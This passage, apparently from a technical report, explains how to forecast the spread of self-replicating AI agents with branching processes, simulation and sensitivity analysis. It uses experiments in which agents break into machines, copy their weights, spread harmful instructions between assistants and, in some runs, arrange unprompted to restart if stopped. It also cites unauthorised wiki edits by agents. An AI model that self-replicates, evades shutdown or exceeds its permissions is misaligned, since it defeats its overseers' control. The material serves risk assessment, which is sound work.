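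When a worm has infected i machines, the average wait for the next infection is roughly proportional to 1/i, and the standard deviation of each wait equals its average. With Rohloff and Başar's settings, the first wait averages 1.2 hours. It accounts for about 61% of the variance in the time the worm takes to infect half of the vulnerable machines, and the first ten waits account for 94%. The standard deviation of that time is about 1.5 hours. During the exponential phase, a delay of that length reduces the number of infected machines at any given moment by a factor of about 3.6, and this factor does not increase as the worm spreads.

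An error in the growth rate keeps compounding, whereas the effect of early luck levels off once a population is growing well. In the branching process at R = 1.25, the standard deviation due to chance settles at about 1.7 times the average size. At R = 1.05 it settles at about 4 times. At exactly R = 1 it keeps growing with the square root of the number of generations, and reaches 4 times the average by the twentieth generation. That is still far less than the factor of 127,000 from the uncertainty in p.

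In the first generation, chance matters more relative to the error in p. That error is only a factor of 1.8. Even if p were known to be 0.2, about a third of copies would fail in all five attempts.

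## Running the uncertainty through a simulation and finding which input matters most

So far p has been the only uncertain input, with c fixed at an assumed five attempts per copy. But evaluators know far less about c than about p. Exact formulas soon become impractical when several inputs are uncertain, so forecasters use *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws the inputs at random thousands of times and records the range of results. A simulation can also show which input contributes most to that range, and so which is most worth measuring better.

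### Two levels of random draws

The simulation needs an outer level for parameter uncertainty and an inner level for chance variation, because a forecast involves both.

1. Draw one value of p from its posterior distribution, one value of c from a distribution that reflects what is known about it, and one value of every other uncertain input. Together these values define one simulated *world*.
2. Calculate R = c × p for that world.
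3. Start with N founding copies and simulate the population one generation at a time, using the same p and c for every copy. If m copies are running and each makes five attempts, the size of the next generation is the number of successes in 5m attempts.
4. Repeat step 3 many times in the same world, and record how often the population dies out and how large it gets.
5. Go back to step 1 and draw a new world. Repeat several thousand times.

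The extinction equation, q = f(q), directly gives the chance of eventual extinction in each world, so it can replace much of step 4. If c is not a whole number, the simulation can draw each copy's number of attempts at random from a distribution with mean c.

With 10,000 simulated worlds, the estimated share with R above 1 is accurate to within about one percentage point, counting only simulation error. Simulating a million worlds would shrink that margin to a tenth of a point, but our estimate of p would still come from only 47 runs.

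Repeating the simulation within each world makes it possible to separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within worlds + variance between the worlds' averages

In the running example, p is drawn from Beta(10, 39), c is fixed at five and there is one founding copy. Differences in p between worlds account for 9% of the variance in the size of the first generation, 40% in the fifth and 65% in the tenth. With ten founding copies, the share in the tenth generation is 95%, because chance variation in the separate lines partly cancels out. An analyst who needs only the overall range can therefore simulate one population per world and use the computing time to simulate more worlds.

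Three results are worth reporting: the share of worlds with R above 1, the chance of extinction for a stated number of founding copies, and low, middle and high values for the population size at a few chosen generations.

The table gives such results for a hundred founding copies. Only p is uncertain in the middle column, while the last column also treats c as uncertain, with a median of 5 and a 90% chance of lying between about 2 and 12. The sizes are averaged over chance variation within each world.

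| Result | Only p uncertain | p and c uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds with R above 1 | 50% | 49% |
| Share of worlds with R above 2 | 0.1% | 12% |
| Size of generation 10, 5th percentile | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Size of generation 10, median | 100 | 85 |
| Size of generation 10, 95th percentile | 6,700 | 1.8 million |

Uncertainty about c hardly changes the share of worlds above the threshold, because the median of R is close to 1 either way. But it greatly increases how far R might be from the threshold. The chance that R exceeds 2 rises roughly a hundredfold, and the high forecast for the tenth generation rises from thousands of copies to nearly two million. A report that gave only the share above the threshold (the first row) would omit these increases.

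### One unknown rate, shared by every copy

Step 3 keeps p the same for every copy in a world, from the first to the thousandth. We don't know the agent's success rate, but all its copies share it.

This has a large effect on the forecast when there are many founding copies. In a world with success probability p, all N founding lines die out with probability q(p)^N. The forecast averages this over the posterior:

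chance of extinction = average of q(p)^N over the possible values of p

If R is at most 1, q is 1, so q^N is also 1 for any number of founders N. If R is above 1, q is below 1, and q^N shrinks towards zero as N increases. With many founders, the average of q^N across worlds therefore approaches the probability that R is at most 1, which is 50% in the running example.

Two common shortcuts give a very different answer. One fixes p at its posterior mean, 10/49, in every world, and the other draws a new p from the posterior for every copy. The table compares the resulting chances of extinction at five attempts per copy.

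| Founding copies | One p per world | p fixed at its mean | New p for every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | practically 0% | practically 0% |

With a hundred founders, both shortcuts predict almost certain growth from data that support growth and extinction equally. Fixing p at its posterior mean gives an R of 1.02, just above the threshold, and excludes the possibility that R is below 1. Fixing p at the observed rate of 9/47 gives an R of 0.96 and predicts certain extinction for any number of founders. Both values are reasonable estimates of p, and they differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

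If the simulation draws a new p for every copy, high and low draws cancel across the population, so the average success rate among many copies always ends up close to 10/49, even though the simulation uses the whole posterior. Drawing a new p for every attempt gives the same result as fixing p at its mean, because each attempt succeeds with probability 10/49 regardless of the others.

A related mistake can happen after a correct simulation. The chance that one founder's line dies out is 81%, and an analyst might raise this to the tenth power to get an 11% chance that all ten founders' lines die out. The correct figure is 55%, because the fates of the lines are independent only when p is known. If the first nine lines have died out, p is probably low, and the tenth is likely to die out too.

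Some differences between copies are real. Copies may land on networks with different defences and so have different success probabilities. Those differences belong in the inner level, with a separate draw for each network or host. If evaluators had tested many targets and fitted a hierarchical model, the simulation would draw two values in each world: the average success rate across hosts and the amount by which hosts vary. It would then use those values to draw a rate for each host that a copy meets.

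### Palisade's simulator

Palisade built a public simulator to show how its results might scale. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator takes the replication times and success rates from the experiments, chains copies together and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. The researchers describe this as an upper limit, because the test conditions were much easier than real ones.

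The Decoder gives the simulator's inputs but not the rule that combines them. A simple rule comes very close to the published figure. Suppose each copy makes one attempt per round, succeeds with probability p and keeps running whether or not it succeeds. The population then multiplies by 1 + p in every round. One replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so 12 hours allow 16 rounds of 45 minutes. With Opus 4.6's 29 successes in 36 runs, a single copy becomes

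(1 + 29/36)¹⁶ ≈ 12,800

copies. This is a reconstruction, and a different rule could produce a similar total. It is still useful for showing how uncertain a figure like 13,000 is. At the two ends of the Wilson interval for 29/36, 65.0% and 90.2%, the same rule gives about 3,000 and 29,000 copies.

The length of a round matters much more than the uncertainty about p, which changes the result by a factor of ten. Shortening each round from 60 to 30 minutes increases the number of rounds from 12 to 24 and the number of copies from about 1,200 to about 1.4 million, a factor of about 1,200. The Decoder reports an average of about 50 minutes per successful hop for Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's unbroken chain. At that speed, an agent with Opus 4.6's success rate would reach about 5,000 copies in 12 hours.

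Other kinds of replicator could be far slower than the Opus population, which doubles every 53 minutes in the reconstruction. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a small model spreading across household devices might take days to double.

The published description does not mention copies being removed, and the reconstruction reaches 13,000 without removal. To show the effect of removal, the last column of the next table assumes that a fifth of the copies disappear in each round, so the population multiplies by 1 + p − 0.2. The ranges come from the Wilson intervals for p.

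| Agent | No removal, after 16 rounds | A fifth removed per round |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 29/36 | 12,800 (3,000 to 29,000) | 1,950 (380 to 5,000) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 9/47 | 16 (5 to 90) | 0.9 (0.2 to 6.6) |

Removal reduces the Opus population but leaves it growing quickly, while for Qwen3.5-122B it determines whether the average population grows at all. Without removal, the whole range for Qwen is above one copy, because a simulation that leaves it out can never predict extinction.

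The Opus figure also assumes that each replica is as capable as Opus, but Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B. If the original Opus agent kept succeeding 81% of the time and every copy succeeded at Qwen's rate of 19%, the same 16 rounds without removal would give about 65 copies instead of 12,800. For forecasting growth after the first generation, the assumption about the copies' capability matters more than the statistical uncertainty in Opus's success rate.

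### Changing one input at a time

The simplest kind of *sensitivity analysis* is to recalculate a forecast with one input changed and the others held constant. It requires a base case and a low and a high value for each input. For a fair comparison, these values should be equally extreme for every input, so the table uses 90% ranges for the running example.

| Input changed | Low value | High value | Range of R |
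|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability, p | 11.8% | 30.4% | 0.59 to 1.52 |
| Attempts per copy, c | 2 | 12 | 0.38 to 2.30 |

Both ranges include the threshold, so neither input can be ignored. The range for c is about twice as wide as the range for p, which comes from Palisade's data. The range for c is an assumption, chosen to represent someone who thinks five attempts is a reasonable guess but would not be surprised by two or twelve.

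A *break-even value* is the value of an input at which the conclusion changes, here from extinction to possible growth. With p at the observed 9/47, the break-even value of c is 47/9, or about 5.2 attempts. Calculating it requires no assumed range for c, which helps when there is little evidence for one. A security expert who can't estimate how many hosts a copy would try may still be able to judge whether the number is likely to be above five.

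Break-even values can also allow for the uncertainty in p. R reaches 1 at 3.1 attempts per copy if p is at the top of its Wilson interval (32.5%), and at 9.6 attempts if p is at the bottom (10.4%). The entire interval for R would therefore be below 1 if copies were shown to make three attempts or fewer, and above 1 if they were shown to make ten or more. Either finding would settle the direction of the forecast without more replication runs.

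Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when inputs change together. R is 0.24 when p and c are both at the low ends of their ranges and 3.65 when both are at the high ends, but neither value appears in the table above.

Epidemiologists often start with the one-at-a-time method. *COVID-19 among people experiencing homelessness in England* first substituted low and high values for one input after another, including the reproduction number, the death rate among infected people and the share who accepted an offer of accommodation. It then took the three inputs that most influenced infections and deaths, added a fourth that described mixing with the general population, and varied all four together at random. This keeps the joint analysis small, but it could miss an input that matters only in combination with another.

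*Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, a case study of Cornell University, describes a fuller version. The modellers first chose plausible ranges for inputs that nobody had measured well among students by June 2020. They then ran their simulation with 2,000 sets of values chosen by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides each input's range into equal slices and takes one value from each slice. This covers the ranges more evenly than random draws. They fitted a linear equation to the results to estimate how much each input alone changed the number of infections.

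### How much of the variance each input supplies

In the simplest growth model, the contributions of p and c can be calculated exactly. Because R = c × p, the logarithms add:

log R = log c + log p

If the two inputs are independent, their variances add too:

variance of log R = variance of log c + variance of log p

Nine successes in 47 runs give a variance of 0.090 for log p. We assume c has a *log-normal* distribution, meaning that log c follows a bell curve. With a median of five for c and a standard deviation of 0.54 for log c, c has a 90% chance of lying between about 2 and 12. The variance of log c is 0.54², or 0.292. The two variances add up to 0.382, and c accounts for 76% of that total.

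The next table shows how different kinds of new information would narrow the forecast. It gives the factor by which R is uncertain in either direction, assuming the observed success rate stays the same.

| Information | 95% uncertainty in R, either way |
|---|---|
| 47 runs, c between 2 and 12 | a factor of 3.4 |
| 94 runs, same range for c | a factor of 3.1 |
| Unlimited runs, same range for c | a factor of 2.9 |
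| 47 runs, c between 3.2 and 7.8 | a factor of 2.2 |

Doubling the number of runs barely reduces the uncertainty in R, and even perfect knowledge of p would leave R uncertain by a factor of 2.9. Halving the uncertainty in log c helps far more. An evaluator with money for another 47 runs would learn more about growth by studying how many suitable hosts a copy could reach and how long it could operate before someone removed it.

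This result assumes that the 47 runs, all against one machine, represent the hosts that copies would meet. If the intraclass correlation between runs on the same machine is 0.1, the variance of log p rises from 0.09 to about 0.50. Most of the total variance (63%) then comes from p instead of c, and runs on new machines would be very valuable.

The calculation also assumes that p and c are independent, but they might not be. Copies on poorly defended networks could have both more time and easier targets, which would make p and c high together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, R is uncertain by a factor of 4.2 instead of 3.4. The correlation could also be negative. Guan and colleagues observed replicas cycling through difficult targets until an attack worked, so hard targets may involve many attempts, each with a low success rate. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the factor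 to 2.5. If inputs are related, the simulation has to draw them together in step 1, because separate draws would produce unlikely combinations.

### Sobol indices

For models more complicated than a product of two numbers, analysts use *Sobol indices*, which divide the variance of a simulation's output among its inputs. Every input has two of them. The *first-order index* measures what the input contributes on its own:

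first-order index = variance of the average output given this input / total variance

To calculate the numerator, we fix c at two attempts, average the forecast over all values of p, then do the same for three attempts, four and so on. The numerator is the variance of these averages, so the more they differ, the larger the index for c. The index equals the share of the forecast's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of c.

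The *total index* also includes interactions, which are effects that depend on the values of other inputs:

total index = average variance of the output given all the other inputs / total variance

An input's total index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if we knew every other input. An input with a total index near zero can safely be fixed at a single value.

For log R, the first-order and total indices are the same, at 76% for c and 24% for p, because the effects of the two inputs add. For R itself, c alone accounts for 76% of the variance and p alone for 18%. The remaining 6% comes from their interaction, because an extra attempt adds more to R when p is high. The total indices, which include this interaction, are 82% for c and 24% for p.

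The sensitivity indices depend heavily on which output is analyzed. For the size of the tenth generation, c alone accounts for only about 3% of the variance and p alone for almost none. The other 97% comes from their interaction, because the very large populations that dominate the variance occur only when both inputs are high. Someone looking only at first-order indices would conclude that neither input mattered. Analyzing the logarithm of the population size avoids this problem and gives the same indices as log R.

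Similarly, time per replication has an index of zero for R because R doesn't depend on speed. But in the reconstruction of Palisade's simulator, it was the most influential input for the number of copies after 12 hours. Forecasters therefore need to decide which result they care about before asking which input matters most.

### When an assumption sets the reproduction number

Some published forecasts combine a carefully measured success rate with a removal rate that nobody has measured. One example is in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which studies a worm that spreads between AI agents through messages and shared add-ons, without copying any model weights. *AgentWorm* tested the worm on agents built on five language models, with 450 trials for each model. The success rate ranged from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant.

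To project the spread through a population of 40,000 agents, they assumed that each infected agent meets k = 5 others per cycle of interaction, and that an infected agent is cleaned with probability γ per cycle. A cleaned agent can be infected again. With p for the measured success rate, their reproduction number is the rate of new infections divided by the rate of recovery:

R = ln(1 + k × p) / −ln(1 − γ)

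In their tests, no infected agent corrected itself, so recovery depends entirely on people or outside software. They set the recovery rate γ at 5% to represent occasional checks by human operators, which gives an R between 21 and 32 and a long-run infected share of 95% to 97%. They also tried a γ of 50%. R is then only 1.6 to 2.4 by their formula, and the infected share settles between 37% and 58%.

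Switching from the most resistant model to the least resistant raises R by a factor of 1.5, while lowering the recovery rate from 50% to 5% raises it by a factor of 13.5. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed recovery rate than on the results of the 2,250 trials. The success rate across all the trials is 63%, with a sampling uncertainty of about two percentage points either way if the trials are independent. That uncertainty changes R by less than 2%.

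Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up more often can't by itself prevent large-scale infection. At five contacts per cycle, their formula gives a break-even recovery rate of 67% per cycle for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. Few operators could clean up that quickly. But the number of contacts is also an assumption. When Zhang and colleagues reduced it to one per cycle and kept recovery at 50%, R fell below 1 and the infection died out.

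Reporting the share of parameter draws above the threshold does not remove the dependence on assumptions. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, applies an epidemic model to a different kind of spread, in which AI-generated text contaminates training data and the models trained on it produce more such text. The reproduction number in this model is

R₀ = √(β_D × β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M)))

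The subscript D stands for data collections and M for models. β is the rate at which they become contaminated, γ the rate at which someone cleans or retrains them, and μ the rate at which they go out of use. The square root appears because contamination takes two steps to pass from data to models and back.

Wang calculated R₀ for 7,168 combinations of the six inputs. The mean was 2.94 and the median 2.65, and R₀ was above 1 in 98.2% of the combinations. Wang chose the range for each input and treated every value in it as equally likely. Wang says the 98.2% depends on those ranges and is not a measurement of the real world.

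In the running example, the share of simulated worlds with R above 1 depends heavily on the range chosen for c. The share is 49% when c is centred on five attempts. With the same nine successes and relative spread in c, it rises to 86% if c is centred on ten attempts and falls to 12% if c is centred on 2.5. A reader who sees only "86% of simulations show growth" can't tell that the result comes mostly from the assumption about c.

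In Wang's sensitivity analysis of R₀, the rate at which people detect and remove contaminated data has the largest total Sobol index, at 0.32. The contamination rate for data and the retraining rate for models follow at 0.28 each, then the contamination rate for models at 0.20. The rates at which data and models go out of use have indices of about 0.03 or less, so more precise estimates of them would hardly affect R₀. The six indices add up to 1.14. Total indices normally add up to more than one because they count each interaction once for every input involved.

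Three scenarios in the same paper have R₀ values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63, all above the threshold. In the optimistic scenario, people detect and remove 20% of contaminated data per month, and Wang's formula gives a break-even rate of about 25%. In the baseline scenario, detection would have to rise from about 10% to 80% to break even. A modest error in the detection rate could therefore change the direction of the optimistic forecast, while the baseline forecast is much more secure, provided that the model is right.

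### CovidSim and its 940 inputs

This kind of analysis has been done at full scale on CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. The model simulates individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and it influenced the British government's decision in March 2020 to suppress the Covid-19 epidemic. It has 940 inputs, but many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the forecasts of that time. Exploratory tests covered 60 plausible candidates, and the 19 with enough influence went into a final analysis with 3,000 model runs for each of two scenarios.

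Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before infected people isolated. Even in a model with hundreds of inputs, most of the uncertainty can come from a few. Interactions between inputs accounted for no more than 10% to 20% of the variance.

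Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing the relative spread in a model's output by the average relative spread in its inputs measures how strongly the model amplifies uncertainty. For CovidSim, this ratio was about three in the scenario with stricter control measures and about two in the other. The growth model in the running example, with c fixed at five, amplifies the uncertainty in p about sixfold by the fifth generation and 22-fold by the tenth. CovidSim's ratio is lower partly because its epidemics run out of people to infect and its control measures switch on automatically when hospital cases rise.

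The amplification greatly changed the predicted number of deaths. With a reproduction number of 2.4 and strict controls, the original forecast was 8,700 deaths over 800 days. A later version of the model gives 9,500 with its standard inputs, and the average prediction across the uncertain inputs was almost twice that. Outcomes five or six times higher than the original forecast were unlikely but possible.

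Even this wider range did not cover what happened. Observed deaths in the United Kingdom were clearly higher than predicted in the scenario with strict controls. Predictions using a reproduction number of 2.6 and looser controls were closer, but still did not match the data well, and in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Varying the 19 inputs could not correct for a wrong starting date, because every simulation used the same one.

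## What the growth model leaves out, and how observed spread can test it

No choice of inputs could correct CovidSim's wrong starting date, and a forecast of AI spread can have the same kind of error. The range for R in the running example, 0.52 to 1.63, is reliable only if the formula R = c × p is right. The formula assumes that every copy makes the same number of attempts, with the same chance of success, and that hosts never run out. More test runs would narrow the range for p but wouldn't show whether these assumptions are right.

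### Finding hosts and using them up

Palisade's agents knew where their target was. Outside the laboratory a copy would have to search, so c would depend on two other numbers:

c = machines examined × share of them that could host a copy

Suppose one machine in a thousand is both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. At the measured success rate of 9/47, R reaches 1 only if each copy examines about 5,200 machines before someone removes it. A forecaster who sets c to the number of attempts that fit into a typical detection time, such as 240 one-hour attempts, leaves out the search for suitable machines and so overestimates R.

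Scarce hardware also lowers R and limits how large the population can grow. Qwen3.5-122B needs about 119 GB of disk space and ran on two H100 processors in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues point out that few internet-facing servers have suitable processors. This limit is loosening, since the newer Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built at the University of Toronto avoids part of the limit. On a machine without a graphics processor, it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to a model on another captured machine. This makes more machines usable, but a copy without its own model stops working if it can no longer reach any machine that runs one.

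Hosts also differ in difficulty, and the easy ones tend to be compromised first. Over the Toronto team's 15 runs, the agent gained full control of the easiest host in 15 of 15 attempts and of the hardest in 1 of 54. By their counts, the success rate averages 70% on the 16 easiest hosts and 21% on the other 17. If each copy made four attempts and every break-in led to a new copy, R would be 2.8 on the easy hosts and 0.85 on the hard ones. A success rate measured early in an outbreak therefore overstates later growth, while a rate pooled over the whole outbreak understates early growth because most failed attempts are on hard hosts. In the Toronto data, the pooled rate is 34%, compared with 45% if every host counts equally.

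### Defenders, shared failures and adaptation

A large outbreak would attract a response. Patching lowers p, removal lowers c, and defenders who can recognise one copy can look for the same traces elsewhere. Suppose R is 1.5 for five generations and a coordinated response then halves it. The tenth generation would average 1.8 copies, compared with 58 without the response. A typical response could come late, though, because the Toronto worm reached half of its network in about five days, half the median detection time.

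When copies fail together, the average R is unchanged, but extinction is more likely than the branching process predicts. If a software update has a 20% chance of disabling every copy, the chance of extinction is at least 20%, even with a thousand founders.

Copies can also share what one of them finds by luck. In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, the agent found information that worked on every host and passed it to the other copies, and the number of copies jumped. After 80 hours the researchers stopped all the copies except one they had missed, which started a second wave.

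Adaptation raises R, for example through the debugging notes passed between generations in the GLM-5.2 tests. The Toronto agent faced three hosts whose weaknesses became public only after its model's training. It read public information about those weaknesses during the run and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, so patching older weaknesses might not keep p down for long. In two runs, copies also arranged, without being told to, to restart if someone stopped them, which would raise c.

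For a model of fixed ability, using a laboratory value of p in R = c × p probably overestimates R, because searching, scarce hardware, used-up hosts and defenders all lower it. But nobody has measured how much adaptation could raise R.

### When a better model arrives

A new model replaces p altogether. Palisade tested three releases of Claude Opus on the same target.

| Model | Released | Gained full control | Copied the weights | Replica responded |
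|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36/36 | 8/36 | 2/36 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37/37 | 32/37 | 6/37 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35/36 | 35/36 | 29/36 |

All three models could break in, and nearly all the improvement was in installation. The success rate rose 14.5-fold in nine months, far more than the sampling error of either figure. The delta method gives a 95% range of 3.7-fold to 56-fold for the increase. If each model's copies were as capable as the original and made five attempts each, R would rise from 0.28 to 4.0.

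New models matter more the further ahead a forecast looks. Twenty generations could pass within a few days, too short a time for a new model to make much difference. A forecast for next year needs a success rate for models that don't exist yet, which the interval around 9/47 doesn't provide. An existing population could also switch models. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its host, and a copy might fetch a newer model in the same way. Separate forecasts for each assumed level of capability are clearer than a single interval for p wide enough to cover every future model.

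### Fifteen outbreaks in a small network

Letting a whole population spread captures effects that nobody has thought to model. The Toronto study, published in June 2026, ran 15 such tests on its network of 33 hosts, each starting with one agent. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 ± 3.9 hosts and started copies on 20.4 ± 3.2, over 5.1 ± 1.1 generations.

Guan and colleagues don't define their ± figures, but their diagrams of the 15 runs show that the ± for depth is a standard deviation, which describes how much individual runs differ. The depths range from three to seven generations, with a mean of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.1, while the standard error of the mean would be only 0.3. The ± for host counts is presumably a standard deviation too. If so, the 95% interval for the mean number of hosts reached is about 18.6 to 22.2, while a single new run could plausibly reach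 anywhere from 13 to 28.

The variation between runs shows that attacks on hosts in the same run tended to succeed or fail together, which per-host success rates can't show. If each host had been taken over independently, at its observed rate, the number of hosts under full control would have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The observed standard deviation was 3.9, which makes the variance roughly three times as large. One likely reason is that the agent could enter some hosts only with passwords it had found on others. An early success also leaves more copies with more time to work. A simulation that treats every attempt as independent would therefore give too narrow a range.

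In these runs, 306 of 954 attempts (32%) led to a new copy. The population grew roughly linearly and then slowed, whereas with that success rate, unlimited hosts and no removal, it should have grown faster and faster. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining hosts.

Growth may have started out linear partly because all 15 runs shared a fixed pool of 30 graphics processors, enough for about ten simultaneous model requests per run however many copies were active. In a real outbreak, captured processors would add capacity. In a separate test of that step, the agent started with full control of the machine, and it installed a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The Wilson interval for that rate is 51% to 82%.

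No run died out, but the network had no defences that could remove a copy, so this result is not evidence that R would exceed 1 where copies are removed.

A small network that fills up can't show whether growth would continue in a large one. Every agent except the first has exactly one parent, so the average number of new copies per agent over a finished outbreak is always below 1. If a run ends with 20 new copies, for example, the 21 agents made an average of 0.95 copies each, however quickly the population grew.

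Crowding produces that result. When copies occupy 20 of the 33 hosts, 39% remain free, and an agent choosing hosts at random would need an initial R of at least 2.5 to keep spreading. Agents with an initial R of 3 and 30 could both fill most of the network and look much alike at the end, so the final count is a poor guide to initial R. The same limitation applies to GLM-5.2's spread to all eight machines on its test network.

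A large network would take longer to run out of hosts, but most of them might be secure or out of reach. Every Toronto host was vulnerable and reachable from every other, so the 62% of hosts reached there is not a forecast for any other network.

### Estimating R and k from a family tree

A record of which copy produced which makes it possible to estimate R directly. The evaluator takes the copies that appeared early, while most hosts were still free, and averages their numbers of successors. The variance of those numbers, s², gives a simple estimate of the dispersion parameter:

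k = R² / (s² − R)

Suppose ten early copies leave 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 successors. The mean R is 1.5, the variance s² is 6.3 and the dispersion parameter k is 0.47. The low k comes mostly from the one copy with eight successors. If s² is no larger than R, the successors are spread fairly evenly across copies and k is effectively infinite.

A bootstrap interval, computed here by resampling the ten copies, shows how fragile such an estimate is. About 35% of the resamples leave out the copy with eight successors, and R averages only 0.78 in those, so whether growth seems possible in this example depends on one copy.

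*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) applies these methods to harmful content that passes between AI assistants, not to copied models. An assistant reads a document containing harmful instructions, stores them in its memory and repeats them in a document that another assistant reads. For each of four models, the researchers simulated three groups of 30 assistants and planted three harmful documents in each group. When an assistant became infected, they traced the infection to the last document it had read that was planted or came from an infected assistant.

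| Model | Early R (assistants) | Later R | k | Chance that a chain continues one more hop (95% bootstrap interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | over 1,000 | 71% (63% to 77%) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 0.37 | 84% (78% to 90%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 1.18 | 93% (90% to 97%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 98% (97% to 100%) |

R starts above 1 for every model and falls below 1 as uninfected assistants run out. The later values of R are also somewhat too low, because assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others.

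A few assistants caused most of the spread. Across all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others. Without it, Kimi's early R would be 1.42 instead of 2.12. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so a small sample that missed them would give too low an estimate of R.

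The standard error of R is roughly √(s²/n) for n early copies. With s² calculated from the reported R and k, the 95% range for R is about 0.8 to 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.6 to 3.6 for Kimi, and both ranges include 1. An evaluator would need about 60 early copies to distinguish an R of 1.25 from 1 if each copy made five independent attempts. If k were 0.79, the value for all four models together, the evaluator would need about 200. Guan and colleagues publish family trees for their 15 runs, so an evaluator could do the same calculation for a worm that copies itself.

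The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with 36 smaller groups of 3 to 12 assistants. Many of its chains were still going when the simulation ended, including 65 of the 69 that began with DeepSeek. Counting these as failures would make chains look too short, so the researchers divided the number of continued hops by the sum of continued hops and chains that had stopped before the simulation ended. Palisade's chain across three continents needs the same treatment, because Palisade's researchers ended it while the last copy was still working.

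The bootstrap for this column redraws whole groups instead of single hops, so its intervals allow for differences between groups, but not for a move to larger groups. GPT-5.6 Luna's chains tended to die out in the small groups, yet its infections reached 60% to 80% of the assistants in the large ones. This comparison is loose because the large groups also ran for longer and started with three harmful documents instead of one.

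It can also be hard to tell when an outbreak is over. In one of the large groups, a line of infections stalled for 23 time steps and then reached five more assistants, because its documents were still in circulation.

### A population forecast with dates

The *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, forecasts the number of self-replicating AIs running without human oversight. The first wave appears in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026, rising to a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. According to one reply in a discussion of the scenario, the later models are too large for the population to exceed a few million.

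Growth in the scenario also works differently from R = c × p, because most copies earn money and use it to rent computing power. Their growth would depend on their income and on how carefully cloud companies check customers, and Palisade's success rates don't measure either.

By late 2026 no population of that kind was publicly known. On 31 October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still described self-replicating AI as a future that Anthropic warned was coming soon. The known incidents involved agents exceeding their permissions, not copied models. In one, AI agents made more than 15,000 unauthorised edits to a wiki, according to *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (极客公园, 2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. A hidden population is still possible, but 100,000 copies would need a lot of computing power and would be hard to conceal.

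The scenario was more accurate on capability. It placed the first model able to replicate in early 2026, and Palisade reported in May that open-weight models could do so on undefended test machines. The absence of a visible population doesn't show that R is below 1. Perhaps nobody released such an agent, or someone did and its line died out. Even at R = 1.25, a line with a single founder dies out 55% of the time. Five known releases that had all died out would be stronger evidence, because the chance of that at R = 1.25 is only about 5%.

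## Deciding when the forecast includes both extinction and growth

Without a known outbreak to learn from, anyone acting on the running example has to work with an R somewhere between 0.52 and 1.63. Before acting, it helps to know whether more testing could move the whole range above or below 1, and how much that testing would cost.

### How many runs would settle the direction

The estimate of R is c times the observed success rate, so its standard error is c × √(p(1 − p)/n). At the threshold, where p = 1/c, this simplifies to √((c − 1)/n). The 95% Wilson interval for R excludes 1 when the estimate is more than 1.96 of these standard errors away from 1. Solving for the number of runs gives

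n = 3.84 × (c − 1)/(R − 1)²

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. With five attempts per copy, an estimate of R = 1.5 clears the threshold after about 61 runs, but an estimate of 1.1 needs about 1,540. The running example, at 0.957, would need about 8,500. If each run took 30 to 60 minutes, that would mean six months to a year of non-stop testing on one set-up.

Even these figures are optimistic. If the true R is 1.5, about half of all 61-run tests will give an estimate below 1.5 and fail to clear the threshold. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and the formula gives a power of only about 50%. For 80%, the evaluator needs

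n = (1.96 × √(c − 1) + 0.84 × √(R × (c − R)))² / (R − 1)²

| True R | c = 5, 50% power | c = 5, 80% power | c = 20, 50% power | c = 20, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 73 | 185 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 137 | 292 | 674 |
| 1.1 | 1,540 | 3,200 | 7,300 | 15,300 |

Both formulas treat c as known and the runs as independent. If runs on the same target machine are correlated, the evaluator has to multiply n by the design effect. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, any number of runs on one target is equivalent to at most ten independent runs, so one target can't provide the 61 required. Seven targets would need about 65 runs each, or about 450 in total. Twenty targets would need four runs each, or 80 in total.

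### Stopping early

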